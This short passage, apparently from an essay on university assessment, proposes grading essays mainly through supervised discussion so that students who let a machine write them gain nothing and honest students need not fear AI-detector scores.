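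A university can keep the essay for teaching and base most of the mark on a supervised discussion of it. Students who let a machine write the essay would then arrive poorly prepared, and nobody would have to prove how they wrote it. Some would still skip the writing and learn less, but a lecturer can deal with that through feedback and lower marks. Honest students with an unusually smooth style would no longer have to defend themselves against a detector's score.
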